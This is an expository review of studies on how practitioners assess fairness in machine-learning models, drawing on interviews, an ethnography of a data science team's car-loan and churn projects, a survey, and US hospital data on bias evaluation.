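A subgroup check would have shown immediately that the model was unfair. The model predicted failure for every Black man who went on to pass the exam and success for everyone else who passed, so its equal opportunity gap was 100 percentage points. None of the three displays included that number.

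## Interviews about fairness at work

Unlike participants in most experiments, data scientists at work have clients and deadlines, and their data may not record anyone's race or sex. Several research teams have interviewed practitioners about what they do in these conditions.

In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people about projects in 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12. The questions included what "fairness" meant to them and how their team weighed it against deadlines. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees how they tested AI systems for bias. Their projects included sign language translation and facial recognition. Ronnie de Souza Santos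 worked on both studies, so any findings they share are not fully independent.

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews held in 2022 with 11 people at seven big technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or job adverts someone sees. The interviewers asked about everyday work before they raised fairness.

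In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. They knew of only one previous interview study, in which Veale and colleagues talked to people working with public-sector models for tasks such as predictive policing and detecting child mistreatment. According to Holstein and colleagues, the public-sector group had often thought a lot about fairness but was fairly new to machine learning, while the industry group was often experienced in machine learning but fairly new to thinking about fairness.

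### What they mean by "fair"

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people. Twelve defined fairness in terms of data, which they wanted to be balanced, accurate and unbiased. Ten defined it by how the model behaves, for example whether gender affects its decisions, and four saw it as an ethical duty. Most interviewees at first confused fairness with accuracy or robustness. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, which is similar to the reasoning of the students who picked the most accurate model as the fairest.

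Participants often used "balanced" to describe data with a balance of outcomes. One gave a dataset with more patients than healthy people as an example of a fairness concern. Another wanted the training data to be balanced across all "classes", which usually means outcomes, as in scikit-learn's text report. Training data with equal numbers of sick and healthy people may still include very few women.

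Some participants did not think of fairness in terms of groups of people. One took fairness to mean that a model should predict traffic consistently on all types of road. Others worked on remote sensing or wireless communication, where the data may not describe people. Boufaied and colleagues count everyone who had no fairness checks, but some of these projects may have had no groups of people to compare.

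People who build recommender systems distinguished between fairness that rules require and fairness that they don't, and found the latter harder. US law, for example, bars job recommenders but not dating apps from discriminating by race. Fairness to the people who sell products or make videos can also conflict with fairness to those who buy or watch them. Two participants said they had thousands of groups to consider.

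These teams mostly wrote their own metrics. One participant called the initial ones "intuition-based", and a typical project ended with more than five new metrics. A custom metric can suit a product better than a standard one, but half of the participants had trouble reusing their company's older metrics, partly because they were poorly documented. Two teams at the same company may therefore judge similar systems by different standards. A team may also unintentionally choose a metric that its system already passes.

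In 2019, most of the product teams had no fairness metrics, and some had searched the research literature and found none that fitted. One web search team tried to change its image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men. In user studies, many people objected that the company was manipulating results they expected to reflect society. A metric could measure how many women appeared in the results, but it couldn't determine whether the results should reflect the world or show a wider range of people.

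### Relying on ordinary scores

Three of the 26 people in the study by Boufaied and colleagues said their team used explicit fairness metrics, such as equalized odds. Twelve had little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary scores such as accuracy and F1. Another table in the paper gives these numbers as two, eight and 16. By either count, about nine in ten used no explicit fairness metric.

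At the software company, one participant used accuracy, recall and precision to make sure there were "no apparent biases". Another warned that accuracy can hide a model's real performance when the data are unbalanced.

Data scientists can detect unfairness with ordinary scores if they calculate them for each group. Comparing accuracy alone between groups would have revealed the gap in the bank's Model 1. One data scientist in the 26-person study described checking that accuracy didn't differ by gender or age, but for most participants it isn't clear whether they calculated scores by group. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that a model is fair, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

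### Trying cases by hand

Some people test a system by changing one detail and checking whether the answer changes. The sign language team altered shirts, positions and the appearance of hands in its images. A developer in the study by Boufaied and colleagues gave a chatbot the same query in test cases for Christians and Muslims, and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal.

Changing "woman" to "man" on a loan application and checking whether the model's output changes is a practical version of individual fairness. This test can catch a model that responds directly to someone's religion or sex, and it works even without records of which groups real users belong to. But it misses proxies such as occupation, which stay the same when only the stated sex is changed.

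The result also depends on which cases people think of. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three models to detect toxic comments on a social media platform. The researchers had trained Model A in the standard way, Model B to classify a comment the same way when a word such as "gay" or "white" changed, and Model C to perform well on comments mentioning each of several groups. Participants chose a model four times, seeing more information each time.

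| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments with the same verdict whichever identity word they contained | 50% | 74% | 72% |
| People choosing it after seeing overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| After seeing accuracy on comments mentioning minority groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| After seeing sentences with the identity word changed | 7 | 16 | 1 |
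| After running their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

When shown only overall accuracy, 21 of the 24 participants chose Model A, the least fair model. The choice was reasonable given that information, since Model A had the highest balanced accuracy. Many changed their minds when they saw different information.

For the last choice, participants used a purpose-built tool to test groups and sentences they chose themselves. In 54 of their 97 custom sentence tests, they changed only the identity words in a sentence the researchers had supplied. Most of the other sentences were plainly toxic or harmless. For ideas, participants drew on the news, their own experience online and groups they knew to face discrimination, and some struggled to think of anything. They didn't try sentences that are insulting about one group but harmless about another, such as those that play on a stereotype.

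A few hand-made tests are also better at finding a fault than at comparing models. Suppose a tester picks five comments at random and tries every identity word in each. The consistency figures in the table imply that Model A would change its verdict on at least one of the five about 97% of the time. Model B, the most consistent of the three, would do so about 78% of the time. The tester would probably find a problem with either model and might not notice that one is much better.

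The chatbot developer also had difficulty because the chatbot responded differently when the team reworded a query. The team tried many wordings and picked those for which personal attributes affected the responses least. That makes sense if the product will use only those wordings, but if users type their own questions, testing only those wordings will make the chatbot look fairer than it is.

### Asking colleagues and waiting for complaints

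Several teams in the study by Holstein and colleagues met to imagine everything that could go wrong, then tested for it. One team used these discussions to design a test set. A developer said careful test design had revealed that an image captioning system often labelled women doctors as nurses. A few companies included fairness quizzes in job interviews, hoping to hire people who could spot bias well.

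A team's ability to find and fix bias depends on who is in it. The same developer described complaints that the captioning system recognised major celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others. The team couldn't easily fix this by adding photos, because nobody on it knew what all the missing celebrities looked like. At the South American company, one participant said that a lack of diversity in the team had made some biases harder to identify.

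Many product teams learned about serious problems only when customers complained or journalists wrote about them. One software engineer said you would find out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after releasing a system.

In recent interviews, participants still describe user feedback as part of the process. People who build recommender systems have good reason to use it, because they can't fully predict how users will react to recommendations, and historical data are less useful for testing a system that changes what people look at.

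Complaints are a poor guide to whether a loan model is fair. A refused applicant doesn't see how the bank treated anyone else and can't prove they would have repaid. Even if every creditworthy person refused by Model 1 complained, the bank would hear from 48 people in group A and only 40 in group B. Group A, the larger group, would seem to have more to complain about, although a creditworthy person in group B was five times as likely to be refused.

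Teams also found it hard to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or a sign of a wider problem. Some preferred small local fixes because retraining a model might make it worse for other users. Blocking a particular output sometimes harmed another group. Other fixes worked well enough for the product. For example, the captioning team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which stopped the insulting labels even though the system still couldn't tell doctors from nurses.

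### Adding data and removing columns

When practitioners try to make a system fairer, they often start with the data. In the 2019 survey, 73% of those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem had collected more training data, making it the most common approach. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, seven people used data techniques such as balancing or resampling to promote fairness, two worked on the model, and eleven reported no technique.

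Sometimes a system does need more data. One engineer in Ecuador described a model that made mistakes with Black people because the US dataset didn't match the local population. The company had its own team create and label data. In the 2019 study, the captioning team traced its system's mistakes about women doctors to imbalances in the training data.

But representative data don't guarantee a fair model. If the Retrograde lender's data were expanded with more of its past decisions, until there were as many Black applicants as white ones, the approval rates would still be unequal, and a model would still learn them. Similarly, a team working on automated essay scoring worried that the people who had marked its training essays might be biased. More essays marked by the same people wouldn't remove any bias.

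Some teams create the missing examples artificially. At the software company, participants used image generators to produce people with characteristics missing from the original data, or changed the lighting in existing images. Changing the lighting can reveal whether a system fails in dim light, but a generator trained on few examples of a group may not portray it accurately. Another practitioner, in the study by Boufaied and colleagues, said AI-generated images were a fairness concern that the team hadn't recognised at the start.

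Removing columns takes less work than the other approaches but, unlike them, gives no information about how the model treats people. One machine learning engineer reported removing city and gender and finding the model "more fair without them", but the published account doesn't include how the team measured that. A data scientist met with the finance department to agree on requirements, which included leaving out a column about "special abilities".

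Removing a feature may be appealing partly because it takes little work. A recommender engineer told Yan and colleagues that when the company's fairness team asked engineers to remove one feature, they would normally just do it, but requests that needed a lot of work led to a broader discussion.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many of the product teams in the 2019 study had no data on their users' race or gender, or had it only for whole regions or organisations. Companies that make software for US schools, for example, often can't collect such data because of school policies and federal privacy law. In the survey, 70% of those asked said tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

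Averages for a school or neighbourhood are a weak substitute for demographic data on individual users. One participant pointed out that a company may know a school's demographics without knowing that only gifted students use its product. If those students are mostly from one group, the company can learn little about how the software treats other groups by comparing schools.

Another approach is to guess people's demographics. A team working on automated hiring had only names and internet addresses for one dataset, so it built a tool called the "SETHtimator" to estimate each person's sex and ethnicity, but decided not to use it. The data scientist who described the tool said it was buggy, and others worried that such tools would need their own fairness checks.

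Even a guess that is usually right can hide much of a gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A tool guesses the group correctly for 80% of the people in each, and its errors have nothing to do with who gets approved. Then:

- Approval rate among people guessed to be in group A = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
- Approval rate among people guessed to be in group B = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

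The apparent gap is 18 points instead of 30, and the disparate impact ratio appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the tool's errors are related to approval, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. For example, the tool might mostly recognise members of group B who live in poorer areas, where the model approves fewer people.

Researchers have proposed encryption that would let companies use demographic data only for checking fairness. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that much of the difficulty would be persuading policymakers and others that the encryption was secure and that using it was worth the risk of a leak.

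### What the client asked for

Sixteen of the 26 people in the study by Boufaied and colleagues said fairness played no part when their team weighed performance, usability and deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. When choosing between fairness and missing features, 16 again put features first. One AI researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

Several interviewees explained this by what the client or employer had requested. A developer said there was no trade-off because nobody had required fairness. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. This constrains contractors because clients may not want to pay for the time that extra testing takes.

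The argument is weaker if clients see only overall accuracy, because they don't know what they are choosing and can't ask for a different balance between groups. In the toxic comment experiment, Model B's balanced accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than Model A's, but its classifications were much less likely to change when the identity word changed. Some clients might accept that trade-off if someone offered it.

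One practitioner delivered on time but told the supervisor or customer about unresolved fairness problems. Another would ask the customer for a later deadline, but still put performance first. Telling customers about a fairness problem lets them decide whether to accept it, although it doesn't make the model fairer.

### Too little time

All 11 recommender engineers and researchers said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. All spent more than half their time building and validating models. At the South American company, participants also said pressure for quick results had kept them from examining bias in depth.

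Lack of time is a convincing reason for not comparing thousands of groups or developing a new metric, but a less convincing one for skipping a check that takes a few lines of code when the data include a group column. In the Retrograde experiment, nobody in the control group made that check, though no employer was hurrying them.

Complaints about time can also be about priorities. Most of the people Yan and colleagues interviewed were neutral about spending more time on fairness. One said it made sense for the organisation to put more effort into "important" metrics. Another said the harm done by a former employer's platform wasn't bad enough to justify spending half their time on it.

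That fits the earlier interviews, in which most people said their organisation didn't generally reward fairness work, and some did it in their own time. In the accompanying survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said none. Giving employees time for fairness work may not change much if their performance reviews depend on other work.

### What the law allows

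At the big technology companies, legal teams told engineers early on which columns they must not use because of regulations or company policy. The engineers appreciated this. One said that a "no" from the legal team was clear and came with reasons.

Leaving race out of a model can help a company comply with a law or policy against using it directly, but it doesn't show that the model treats racial groups alike, since proxies for race may remain. Whether the company may still keep data on race purely for testing can depend on the country and industry. An engineer who hears only that race is off limits may not think to ask about this.

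Some companies may also avoid measuring unfairness because finding it might increase their legal liability. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations did this. Their own participants had overwhelmingly positive views of their legal teams, so they don't provide direct evidence of it. But the researchers spoke only to technical staff, and a company's lawyers might describe the risks differently.

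### Whose job it is

All 11 recommender engineers and researchers said their company had a fairness or "responsible AI" team, so engineers could in principle leave some fairness questions to specialists. But the team usually joined only after the engineers had released a system for testing with real users, and most of the engineers could choose whether to follow its advice.

Because fairness staff joined projects late, they sometimes commented on outdated designs or used terms that the engineers didn't know. Several engineers wished the fairness staff had joined earlier, and engineers also wanted clearer reasons for the staff's recommendations. Legal teams, which got involved at the start and gave definite answers, had much more influence over what went into the model.

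Smaller teams may have nobody to refer fairness questions to. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, ten people said their organisation kept no official record of fairness requirements, and only four mentioned managers or other leaders helping to interpret them. One AI researcher described a supervisor who looked into fairness concerns and assigned tasks. Without someone in that role, a developer may assume the client will raise any concerns, while the client assumes the developer has checked.

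At the South American company, which had professional testers, data scientists and programmers still did most of the fairness testing. The testers helped define scenarios but had little say in decisions about the data or how to evaluate the model, so the people who had built a model often decided whether it was fair.

### What has changed since 2019

The clearest change is at large companies. In the 2019 interviews, people pushed for fairness on their own initiative, often without support from leadership. By 2022, everyone in the recommender study had a fairness team to consult and felt that assessing fairness was an explicit part of the job, but they still gave it little time. The two studies recruited different people working on different products, so the contrast may partly reflect who took part.

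Toolkits have also reached some practitioners. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, a data science manager used Fairlearn to examine trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and an AI researcher mentioned libraries from IBM and Microsoft. But they were exceptions among the 26 participants. Although the toolkits had been free to download for years, many of the others were still observing their data, looking at ordinary scores or not checking at all.

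Language models have added new problems, and people working with them complained about made-up answers and unfair behaviour that was hard to remove. These models also don't always produce a simple decision that someone can count for each group, so it is tempting to test a few cases by hand. This makes it especially easy to misjudge a chatbot whose answers change with the wording.

### Who agreed to talk, and what they had reason to say

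People who volunteer to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press, and many contacts declined because they feared leaks. Yan and colleagues also think fairness probably mattered more to their participants than to recommender engineers in general. Boufaied and colleagues left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages, which should have reduced this bias, but about 40% of the roughly 102 people who showed interest later declined or stopped responding.

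Participants also have reason to make themselves and their employers look good. Everyone in the recommender study expressed a personal interest in fairness, but expressing interest is easier than acting on it. The same motive makes an admission that fairness comes last more believable than a claim that it comes first, and the 16 people who said their team left fairness out had nothing to gain in the interviews by saying so.

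The interview questions could also shape the answers. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked how participants conducted fairness or bias testing, which assumes they did some. One person replied that the team had checked whether the model gave good results on new data. The researchers counted this as part of fairness testing, though nearly every machine learning project runs this check.

When someone in the 26-person study was unfamiliar with fairness, the interviewer explained it and gave an example of a system favouring wealthy people. The participant who had equated fairness with 80% accuracy gave better answers after this explanation. Boufaied and colleagues report that participants' understanding became more nuanced during the interviews, but some of that change may have come from what the interviewer taught them. Their later answers are weaker evidence than their earlier ones of how they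 had understood fairness while doing their jobs.

Interviews can also miss fairness work that people have done. Some product managers in the 2019 study first said they had no experience of fairness problems, then remembered relevant cases when the researchers asked about surprising results. Someone who compares error rates across regions may not call it fairness work.

Documents can help check such accounts. De Souza Santos and colleagues compared some interviews with test plans and internal records, but they didn't measure how fair the finished systems were. None of the 26 participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues agreed to further contact, so the researchers couldn't later ask the engineer who had removed city and gender how the team knew the model was fairer.

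## Observation inside a data science company

People interviewed about a project usually describe it after it has ended, and may leave out decisions that seemed minor. Samir Passi, a researcher at Cornell University, saw such decisions as they happened by taking a job as a data scientist. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one project, a model for a company that sold car dealers the details of people who needed loans. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) uses that project and another to show how a team decides whether to trust a model.

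### Six months on the team

Passi worked from June to November 2017 at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company that owned more than 100 businesses in fields such as health, law and cars. A central team of eight to eleven data scientists, including Passi, built models for these businesses. Passi got the job through the company's technical interviews, led two projects that neither paper describes, and worked on several others. Passi also conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes.

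Working as a colleague gave Passi access to meetings where people changed their minds, but it also affected what they said. Data scientists were surprised when Passi asked them to explain things they assumed a colleague would know. Business staff hesitated to criticise the data science team and made polite remarks such as "your team did its best". The company knew about the research and could limit what Passi recorded, though it had no say in the analysis.

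The two papers use different pseudonyms for the company and its staff, but some of the quotations match, so the car-loan project is evidently the same in both. *Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020) also draws on six months with a corporate data science team. The papers therefore probably describe one workplace, so their agreement doesn't show that other companies work the same way.

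### From a good lead to a credit score of 500

CarCorp, as Passi and Barocas call the car-loan business, collected details online from people with bad credit or little credit history. It sold these "leads" to dealers, who decided whether to finance them. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. To build a model, the team had to turn "better" into something it could predict, known as the target variable. It tried several versions:

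1. **Lead quality.** Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. Dealers had different rules, so the data scientists planned to match each person with the dealers most likely to say yes.
2. **Dealers' decisions.** Matching required records of whom each dealer had accepted. Few dealers shared these, and they had little reason to. The data scientists advised CarCorp to start collecting them and looked for a substitute.
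3. **Credit score ranges.** Dealers relied heavily on credit scores, but US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 10% of leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500.
4. **A score above 500.** Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. With a single cut-off, most of the overlaps no longer mattered. But many people were in the 476–525 range, which could put them on either side.

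At best, the models for this last target did slightly better than a coin flip. The team added free tax data by ZIP code, which didn't help. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying them first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

By then, people had begun to treat the substitute as the goal. The original problem had been to find leads that dealers wanted, but a business analyst told Passi that the project had failed because it was hard to tell different kinds of bad credit apart.

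### Fairness decisions that looked like data problems

Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system. But the staff's choices affected who would get a chance at a loan.

When the team defined a good lead as someone a dealer would finance, it put the dealers' interests first. If it had put borrowers first, it might have defined a good lead as someone who got a loan they could afford. CarCorp had a commercial reason for its definition, since dealers were its paying customers, but nobody seems to have treated it as a choice between dealers and borrowers.

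The team switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores because it lacked data, and this had a larger effect. With matching, someone with a score of 480 could still go to a dealer who had accepted similar people, but under the cut-off CarCorp would reject that person for every dealer, even if some had financed people with scores below 500 before.

It isn't obvious which version is fairer. Passi and Barocas point out that a model trained on dealers' decisions would learn any prejudice in them, while a cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Someone who mainly wants more people to get loans might prefer matching, and someone more worried about biased dealers might prefer the cut-off. The staff could have debated this, but the missing records had already left them with only one option.

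Cleaning the data could also have excluded people. The data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed this was an error, and wanted to fix it. The director of data science replied, "Don't fix anything, please!", and the chief technology officer explained that such people might have debts or a past bankruptcy. A data scientist working alone might have removed them, and the finished code would have shown only a routine cleaning step.

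The ZIP code data also raised a fairness question, because ZIP code may be a proxy for race. In the published account, the team judged these data only by whether they improved the model.

### Why a later check would miss the problem

Suppose the project had succeeded and the model predicted perfectly who had a score above 500. Suppose also that dealers would have financed 100 people in each of two groups, but that fewer of those in group B had scores above 500:

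| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People a dealer would finance | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, people with a score above 500 | 90 | 60 |
| True positive rate, if "deserving" means a score above 500 | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, if "deserving" means a dealer would finance them | 90% | 60% |

The equal opportunity gap between subgroups would be zero if measured against the model's own target, but 30 points if measured against what dealers would do. CarCorp couldn't calculate the second figure because it didn't have the dealers' decisions, which was also why it had turned to credit scores.

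The disparate impact ratio doesn't depend on the target, so it could still show that the model forwarded fewer people from group B. But anyone who accepted the cut-off could answer that group B had lower scores. The ratio wouldn't show which of the rejected people a dealer would have financed, or whether they would have fared better under another target.

Passi and Barocas describe a similar problem with models that use arrests as a measure of crime. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the training and test data contain the same error, so the model looks accurate when it repeats that error. A subgroup check can detect a different problem, where the target is harder to predict for one group, because the model then makes more mistakes about that group.

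CarCorp never had a finished model, so the project can't show that its choice of target harmed anyone. It does show how early in a project such choices are made. Most of the fairness experiments gave participants a target, so the researchers could not observe how people choose one.

### When 30% was good enough and 76% was not

The other project Passi and Jackson describe was for a business they call DeltaTribe, which sold customer management services to clients in fields such as dentistry and car sales. DeltaTribe wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. The data scientists had two models, with "accuracy" of about 20% and 30%. By accuracy they meant precision, the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who did leave.

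The director of data science was disappointed in both models, and a DeltaTribe analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said his expectations were "shattered". The scores never improved, but the data scientists became less disappointed. They argued that people cancel for reasons no dataset records, and that some correct predictions were better than none. They also began ranking customers by risk of leaving instead of labelling them as leaving or staying, which the director said would "deemphasize the 30%".

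The ranking was useful because a business that can phone only some of its customers needs to know whom to call first. And 30% is a good result if only a few customers in every hundred leave.

The two sides also wanted different things from the model. DeltaTribe's chief technology officer wanted to catch everyone who might leave, while the data scientists were trying to avoid flagging customers who would stay. If the business contacted 2,700 customers a month and all 500 likely leavers were among them, he said, "that's gold for me". The data scientists would have scored the "accuracy" of that list as 500 / 2,700, or about 19%, lower than either of the models that had disappointed them. A list of 100 customers with 90 real leavers would score 90% but miss the other 410.

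Intuition counted for more than performance metrics when the team presented its results. The project manager showed which columns mattered most in the models, and the director asked, "Do these results match your gut feeling, your intuition?" An analyst answered, "Definitely!" Within minutes, both analysts had called the results useful. Performance metrics came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customers' accounts.

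One analyst asked why a column that DeltaTribe considered important ranked low. The project manager replied that the business might already be handling that issue well, which would make the column less useful for predicting who would leave. That could be true, but comparing the ranking with the company's expectations tests very little if a match confirms the model and a mismatch counts as a discovery. In another project, though, business staff rejected a model because its results only confirmed what they already knew.

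The DeltaTribe analysts agreed to pilot the results, but CarCorp's staff refused to pilot a model with a score of 76%. According to Passi and Jackson, the data scientist had reached that figure by deleting everyone in the 476–525 range. The model's decisions were hard to explain because it was a neural network, and CarCorp's project manager recalled the presentation as little more than "do you like these numbers?"

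CarCorp's staff had good reason for doubt. The 76% was again precision, the share of people labelled "above 500" who really were. Passi and Jackson compare it with a 50/50 guess, but that is the right comparison only if half of the remaining people had scores above 500. The deletion also flattered the model, because CarCorp couldn't leave out borderline people in real use without knowing their scores. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people whom the model labels "above 500" come from the deleted range, and half of those labels are right. Precision then falls to 68%:

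(700 × 0.76 + 300 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.682

The people near the cut-off were also the ones for whom a mistake mattered most.

Passi and Jackson saw staff break disappointing scores down into types of mistake but often accept good scores without question. This habit could hide unfairness, because checking subgroups also requires breaking a score down. The bank's Model 1 was right about 85% of applicants overall, so a team with this habit might never have checked its results for group B.

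### Whether teams still work this way

Fairness toolkits were not yet common in 2017, but one would not have solved CarCorp's main problem, because its metrics would have been calculated for a target the team had already chosen, the credit score. AI assistants may have changed this work more than toolkits have, since they can write the code for a new target in minutes and let a team try many targets with less discussion of each. The scoring guide in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives no credit on one item for a model whose target was derived from the same columns used to predict it. Such a model can score very well without predicting anything new.

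The recent studies closest to Passi's in method looked at different kinds of workplace. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) studies computer vision research labs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks that one of its authors spent in 2025 with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers and teaching experts worked out together what counted as a good answer, then divided the scoring between people and another language model. So this team also negotiated what "good" meant, but it wasn't in a company and the study wasn't about fairness.

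Interviews suggest that data scientists still change targets to suit their data. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare in late 2023. One had wanted to predict heart complications in people with diabetes but found them hard to predict, so switched to kidney problems. The model's inputs already included kidney measurements closely related to the new target. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

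Guerdan and colleagues found that people were often flexible about whether a target measured the right thing but strict about performance. One participant went ahead with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and 0.5 is chance. But another participant stopped a project whose model scored well at predicting the results of tests for coeliac disease. This data scientist had asked how patients got into the data and noticed that doctors had tested only those who already looked ill, so the model might have failed on everyone else.

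In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues, including Barocas, reviewed 161 studies. They conclude that many teams now consider bias while still defining the problem, unlike the team Passi observed. However, 106 of the studies used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work. The finding may therefore mean that practitioners have become more careful, or that they have become better at describing careful practice.

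Regulation can force a team to discuss fairness openly. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around US lending, where examiners inspect lenders for discrimination. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending, and required tests were standard. But one lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions matched each group's past default rates. This match is reassuring only if worse loan terms didn't help cause those defaults.

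Lenders still negotiate what counts as good enough. Executives can keep the original model if a fairer one costs too much. One interviewee said modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another asked why a firm that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Many lenders also withheld both race data and fairness test results from the modellers. An engineer said after a bad result the modellers "would just be told to change the model", without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong.

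## Surveys and published code

Passi watched one data science team, and most of the interview studies covered no more than a few dozen people. These samples are too small to estimate how often people choose a model without checking its fairness. Surveys and published code cover many more people and models, but they give very different impressions.

### A survey of people who already work on fairness

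Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, surveyed software engineers, data scientists and managers through Prolific. They used the site's filters to find people who could program and called themselves highly motivated at work. They also asked anyone without experience of machine learning and fairness not to take part.

The researchers kept 117 of the 197 responses. They excluded 20 people who had never developed machine learning systems and 32 who had never worked on a project where fairness mattered. They also excluded people who failed attention checks, gave too little background, or sent answers that a language model had probably written.

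These exclusions make sense for studying how experienced people handle fairness, but they rule out using the survey to estimate how many people never deal with it. The 32 were 18% of the 177 respondents with machine learning experience, and the true share is probably higher because the notice asked such people not to take part.

Of the 117 respondents who remained, 86 (74%) had used at least one of three families of fairness definition at work. One family covers treating similar people alike, and Ferrara and colleagues gave fairness through unawareness as an example of it, so the 86 could include people who had only ever deleted the sex column from their data.

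In one study, all but 21 people reported some experience with Fairlearn. Few of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used toolkits. The two studies recruited very different people, and "some experience" could mean anything from a tutorial to regular use.

Respondents also compared fairness with six other qualities, including accuracy and security, in fields they knew. In most fields, the majority ranked fairness lower, even though respondents had been chosen for their experience with it. Law was an exception, with fairness ranked ahead of accuracy. In medicine and health, fairness ranked well below most of the other qualities, though only 14 people answered for the medical and scientific fields. The interviewees also treated fairness as secondary.

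### What hospitals report

The best figures for a whole industry come from US hospitals, which use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, funds an annual hospital survey and published the results in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

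The survey asked how many of a hospital's models had been evaluated for accuracy and for bias using data from the hospital or its health system. The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know".

| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
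| Evaluated some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |

Nong and colleagues had already published the 2023 results in the journal *Health Affairs*. In its summary, the University of Minnesota reported that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias. The 44% counts only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, so it doesn't mean that the other 56% never checked for bias.

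In 2024, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they had evaluated their models for bias. ONC appears to include them in the total, in which case about 5% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models. The share that had not checked most of their models for bias was therefore between 22% and 43%, depending on how many of the "don't know" hospitals had checked most of theirs.

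The share of hospitals that checked at least one model for bias rose only from 73% to 74%. Nearly all of the progress came from more thorough checking rather than from hospitals starting to check.

In 2024, 62% of hospitals in a larger health system had evaluated all or most models for bias, compared with 31% of independent hospitals. Among for-profit hospitals, the figure was 83%, the same as their figure for accuracy, and both were 85% in 2023. These hospitals may check for bias and accuracy together, or a few large chains may have given one answer for many hospitals, which would make the sample less informative than its size suggests.

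Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them than hospitals using models for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suspected that people wrongly regard administrative models as low-risk. But if a hospital double-books patients predicted to miss appointments, a model that wrongly flags people from one group will make them wait longer.

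*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey and covers which hospitals use AI, what they use it for and who built it. It contains no newer figures on bias checks. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% had some from the company that supplies their patient record software, and 55% had some they had developed themselves. Many hospitals are therefore checking a model that somebody else selected, which is a different task from choosing among models they have trained.

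### What "evaluated for bias" can mean

In its question, ONC gave "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors" as an example of what it meant by bias. This is better than leaving the word undefined, but it is loose enough that a hospital could answer yes after comparing false positives for patients with and without diabetes, without looking at race or sex.

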